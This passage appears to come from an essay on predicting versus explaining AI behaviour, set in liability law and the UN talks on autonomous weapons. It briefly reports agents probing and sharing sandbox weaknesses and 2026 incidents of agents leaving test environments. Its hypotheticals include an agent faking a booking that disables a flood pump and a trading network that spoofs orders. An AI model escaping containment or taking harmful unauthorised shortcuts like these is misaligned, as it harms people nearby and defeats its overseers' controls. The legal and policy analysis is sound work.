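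The comparison with molecules is weaker for a system that searches for ways to reach a goal. Unlike molecules, agents can test a barrier for weaknesses and share what they find, as agents on OpenAI's message board did with hundreds of others. An average over many such agents is therefore much less dependable than an average over molecules.

Bank safes are a closer comparison, because their makers have to plan for burglars who are trying to get in. Some safes are rated for 30 minutes, which means that expert testers with a specified set of tools couldn't open them in that time. The rating doesn't depend on where a burglar will drill, but it holds only if his tools are no better than the testers' were. OpenAI runs a similar kind of test when it has its strongest models attack its sandboxes. This test provides much less evidence about a future model that is better at breaking out than any of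 the testers, and a safety case for such a model would have to rely more on limits that people can prove.

thezvi praises OpenAI's list of safeguards but doesn't think that following all of it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He also quotes Sean Heelan, who argues that a company should train models in this way only if it can guarantee that they won't interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses. In Heelan's view, reducing the number of incidents isn't enough, and the difficulty of giving such a guarantee is the company's problem. thezvi would accept some interference if the damage were well within OpenAI's ability to pay and OpenAI did pay for it. He sees potentially catastrophic damage very differently, since no company could pay for it afterwards.

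## Foreseeability in liability law and rules on weapons

If an agent causes damage, the victim may sue the company that built it or the person who used it. In many such cases the court has to decide what the defendant should have expected, which is a question about prediction. Why the agent acted as it did is a separate question, and the law often covers it with a different rule. Governments negotiating over autonomous weapons face both questions and have argued for years about how to word them.

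### The kind of harm, not its course

In negligence, the branch of law that deals with careless harm, people generally have to pay only for harm of a kind that a reasonable person could have foreseen, but they don't need to have foreseen how it would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh had left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell into the hole, and the vapour exploded and badly burned a boy. The boy won because anyone could have foreseen that a child might burn himself on a lamp, even though nobody could have foreseen the explosion.

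In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a cover fell into a vat of very hot liquid. A minute or two later, a chemical reaction that nobody at the factory knew about threw the liquid over a man standing nearby. His employer could have foreseen a splash, but the judges treated the eruption as a different kind of accident, so the man lost his case.

The two results differ largely because the judges described the harm more broadly in the first case. The same choice arises with agents. Almost everything an agent does wrong is foreseeable if the harm is described as "damage from a harmful shortcut", but almost nothing is if it is described as "damage from this exact series of commands".

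Suppose a landlord puts an AI agent in charge of a block of flats and tells it to cut the electricity bill. In 200 nights of trials, the agent twice saves money by switching off equipment that tenants need. The landlord tells it not to do this again but keeps using it. Some months later, the agent books a maintenance visit for the pump that keeps the basement dry. No engineer is coming, but the booking makes the pump's controller shut it down. Rain floods the basement that night and ruins a tenant's piano.

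The landlord could not have predicted the fake booking. But he had seen the agent turn off equipment that people needed, and anyone would expect a flood when a basement pump stops. The tenant therefore has a good argument that the harm was foreseeable.

She must also show that the landlord was careless. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that someone is careless if they omit a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

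B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss. The trials suggest a 1% chance each night that the agent will disable something important. If one such case in ten involves the pump, it rains one night in four, and a flood costs £8,000, the expected loss is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.25 × £8,000 = £2 a night, or £730 a year. A £100 switch that starts the pump whenever the water rises would have been well worth buying. Judges seldom do this calculation with real numbers, but it can be done without knowing how the agent would stop the pump, because it uses only frequencies and costs.

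The result might be different if the fake booking had instead made the tenants' door codes public and a burglar had used them. Two cases of switching off equipment gave the landlord no reason to expect a burglary. What counts as foreseeable also changes with experience. After the incidents of 2026, a developer would find it hard to argue that nobody could expect an agent to leave its test environment.

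### Bathaee on intent and causation

The lawyer Yavar Bathaee argued in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018) that opaque systems undermine common legal tests of intent and causation. Tests of intent depend on what someone was trying to do, and tests of causation often depend on whether the defendant could have foreseen the result.

Suppose a trading firm trains a neural network to make money, and it learns to place large orders and cancel them before anyone can accept, which moves the price in its favour. American law forbids placing an order with the intent to cancel it. The firm never asked for this behaviour, and a neural network has no intent in the legal sense. If nobody can work out why the network placed the orders, it is also hard to show that its designers intended them. If the designers couldn't have predicted the behaviour, they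 may also escape liability for its results.

Bathaee defines the black-box problem as an inability to fully understand how an AI reaches its decisions and to predict them. His tests for intent and foreseeability depend on different halves of that definition. A good explanation of why the orders went out would help assess intent. Foreseeability concerns what the firm could have expected, so records of the network doing the same thing last year would help even if nobody understood how the network worked.

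He rejects both strict liability, under which a defendant pays even if they weren't careless, and detailed transparency rules, because he thinks they would discourage innovation and keep out small firms. He prefers a sliding scale. When a person makes the decision with help from an AI, the usual tests should mostly still work. When the AI acts autonomously, liability should depend on how transparent it is, how its makers or users constrained it, and how closely they monitored it.

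In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin reply that because AI systems lack intentions, the law should apply objective standards of conduct to them and hold the people and companies behind them responsible. The law already treats employers similarly, since they often have to pay for an employee's carelessness at work even if they didn't predict it. This approach deals with much of the problem of intent, but it helps less with causation if the standard is negligence, because the first victim of a new kind of harm may still lose in court. Strict liability would make the developer or user pay in that case, which is the main reason to reconsider Bathaee's objection to it.

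### Recent law on autonomous systems

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. In a Californian version of the flooded basement, the landlord could still argue that nobody had reason to expect the agent to cause that kind of harm.

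In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which the driver was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and reaching for a phone he had dropped. Tesla blamed the driver and said it would appeal. The verdict doesn't bind other courts, but the case shows that a company may have to foresee its customers' behaviour as well as its machine's.

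The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, without proof of carelessness. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for a victim to prove a defect or its link to the harm, she may need to show only that the defect or link is likely. The court then presumes it exists unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. This helps people harmed by opaque systems without requiring anyone to explain how those systems work.

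The EU's AI Act separates prediction from explanation more clearly. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. For example, an employer might buy software for ranking job applicants and use it to choose whom to dismiss. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to assess the risks of such misuse and the foreseeable risks of ordinary use, but neither duty requires them to forecast each output.

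The Act's duties to explain are separate. Providers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output. A person significantly affected by a decision can, in many cases, ask that organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Even a good answer may not let a rejected applicant predict what the software will do with her next application, and the Act doesn't require it to.

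### Holland Michel's two properties

The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. The debate about military systems is over weapons that choose their own targets, and some of these weapons contain no AI. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

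The fullest treatment of the distinction between prediction and explanation in this field is a report for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, asks whether a military system does what people expect and, separately, whether it does so for reasons they can understand. He distinguishes three things that "predictability" can mean:

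- how consistently a system performs its task compared with its past performance
- how well people can anticipate its individual actions
- how well they can anticipate the effects of using it

Holland Michel's example is a drone that maps a network of tunnels by itself. It may perform very consistently, and its operators may have good reason to expect a complete map. But they don't know what is in the tunnels, so they can't know which actions the drone will take. He calls this operational unpredictability and considers it inherent in all autonomous systems, even those that never fail. The third kind of unpredictability matters most to anyone near the tunnels, because a drone that performs as well as ever could still bring down a loose ceiling.

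Holland Michel argues that understandability depends on the person as well as the system. A programmer may understand a targeting program from its code, while a soldier understands it by knowing when it works and when it doesn't. He concludes that neither predictability nor understandability can fully replace the other, and that using complex systems safely and lawfully may require a high level of both. The level of each that people need varies with the mission, the surroundings and the person judging the system.

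Neither understanding an agent's rule nor having a long record of its behaviour is enough alone. Understanding the rule didn't warn the manager that the agent would pay £400 postage for toner, and a long record of sensible purchases wouldn't have either.

In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) answers the tunnel example by pointing out that commanders can't foresee exactly what soldiers will do in a tunnel either. Even a program that always gives the same response to the same input is unpredictable in this sense, because nobody knows which inputs it will get. He thinks we should instead ask whether people can predict what a system will do given particular inputs.

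This is a fair reply to anyone who would ban a machine merely because its exact path is unknown. But a commander needs more than conditional predictions to judge an attack. Even if she knows that a weapon will fire at any lorry carrying a long metal tube, she also has to know whether builders carry scaffolding poles on the road where she plans to use it.

### The Red Cross and the talks in Geneva

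In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. The proposal therefore required that a weapon's effects be explainable as well as predictable. The ICRC also wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest, for example by limiting where and for how long they operate.

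Unpredictable weapons may strike civilians and fighters alike. An attacker must take precautions and weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, which is impossible without some idea of what the attack will do. As in negligence, the effects of the act must be foreseeable, but not its every step. But a court judges negligence afterward, by what the defendant should have foreseen, while a commander has to make the forecast before the attack.

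Governments discuss such weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any member can block a decision. A group of government experts drafted elements of a possible agreement from 2024 to 2026. Their December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), prohibited using a weapon whose effects people could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also called for testing and training so that people would understand the weapon's abilities, limitations and likely effects. The draft did not contain the words "predictable" or "explainable".

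The same draft called for limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. Such limits can rule out some harms without a forecast of what the weapon will do. If a weapon can attack at most three times within a two-kilometre circle, and the limits hold, nobody has to predict its choices to know that a village ten kilometres away is out of its reach. People inside the circle get much less protection.

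According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the July 2026 draft again required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how the weapons operate, and kept the rule about effects. The ICRC also wanted to limit targets to things that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Its example of the danger is a civilian bus that carries troops for a while, then returns to carrying civilians before the weapon strikes. The weapon might behave exactly as its operators predicted and still attack something it shouldn't.

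During the final session, delegates disagreed about what the four words required. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one meeting, records that Australia asked to put "adequately" before "predictable" and "explainable". Britain thought one sentence could cover predictability and reliability, and the next could cover making a system's behaviour explainable to the people who decide on its development and use.

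Speakers from Utrecht University argued that the labels mattered less than the duties. They thought the rule about anticipating effects already required predictability, and that the requirement to understand a weapon's use and effects covered much of explainability. Traceability was the least well covered, so they suggested requiring states to keep records, such as operational logs, that would let people reconstruct what a weapon had done.

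The group adopted its report by consensus in early September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped all four words, and that Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened it. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* relays a Washington Post account, based on documents and unnamed sources, that the two countries' delegations got "predictable" and "reliable" removed.

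Some duties to predict or understand remained after the words were removed. The United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, telling delegates the following week that people must be able to understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances.

| Text | On prediction | On explanation |
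|---|---|---|
| ICRC position, May 2021 | People must be able to predict effects | People must be able to understand and explain effects |
| Draft, December 2025 | People must be able to anticipate and limit effects | People must understand abilities, limitations and effects |
| Draft, July 2026 | The same, plus predictable and reliable operation | Explainable and traceable operation |
| Adopted report, September 2026 | Refers to anticipated effects, without "predictable" | People must be able to understand use and effects, without "explainable" |

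The adopted report isn't binding. Before its adoption, Türkiye said that the elements created no new legal obligations, according to a United Nations transcript. On 21 November, a conference of the convention's members gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the ICRC regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement and again called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. At the end of 2026, therefore, no agreed text called for predictability or explainability by name, though governments could still restore either.

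### Soldiers and dog handlers

Wood thinks explanations are valuable to people who design weapons and investigate weapon failures, but much less valuable to people who use weapons in combat. His paper is therefore not an argument against explainable AI, though it is easy to misread as one.

Many existing autonomous weapons need no special explanation. An anti-radar missile, for example, homes in on signals from radar stations. A soldier who knows when such a missile works and when it doesn't can use it responsibly without being able to repair or redesign it. If an opaque system operates with nobody watching, nobody can read an explanation during the mission. An advance list of everything that might affect its decisions would be either incomplete or too long to use.

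When someone does supervise the weapon, according to Wood, a short explanation may omit the factor that matters, and a long one takes too much time in battle. Some explanations also look informative when they aren't. He cites an image-recognition system that highlighted nearly the same parts of a picture of a dog as evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute". A soldier who had come to trust such displays might approve a bad target because it came with an explanation.

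Wood would rather have each system work with a handler who has trained with it, as military dogs do. He can tell apart six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, including sniffing for food and sniffing for something to roll in. An animal psychologist might be better at explaining dogs in general but worse at predicting what Buddy will do. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and killed 290 people. Wood attributes the mistake to poor teamwork and overconfidence in the ship's system, and thinks better communication could have prevented it.

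The dog comparison supports Wood's claim that someone can predict an opaque system, but it doesn't establish that soldiers would learn to predict AI weapons as well as handlers predict dogs. Unlike a dog, an AI weapon can also start behaving differently overnight because of a software update. Wood assumes that armed forces act in good faith and that the weapons don't keep learning during missions. If either assumption is wrong, a handler's experience is a less reliable guide to what the weapon will do.

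Familiarity with a system is least useful for predicting its behavior when conditions change. Suppose a weapon correctly identifies rocket launchers in 990 of 1,000 desert trials, all watched by its handler, and an explanation shows that it relies mostly on long shapes under tarpaulins. Anyone who reads the explanation can foresee that the weapon might mistake covered stalls in a town's street market for launchers. The handler could not foresee this from the desert trials alone. This is the best reason for requiring explanations, and it fits the claim by Stop Killer Robots, a campaign group, that understanding a system's effects depends partly on explainability.

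Wood could accept much of this, because designers and legal reviewers can study the explanation before anyone uses the weapon. He mainly disagrees with those who want explainable weapons about whether the soldier in the field needs an explanation too. A rule could require explanations during development, trained handlers during use, and the logs that the Utrecht speakers proposed. After an unlawful strike, investigators would need those logs even if the weapon had done what its handler predicted.
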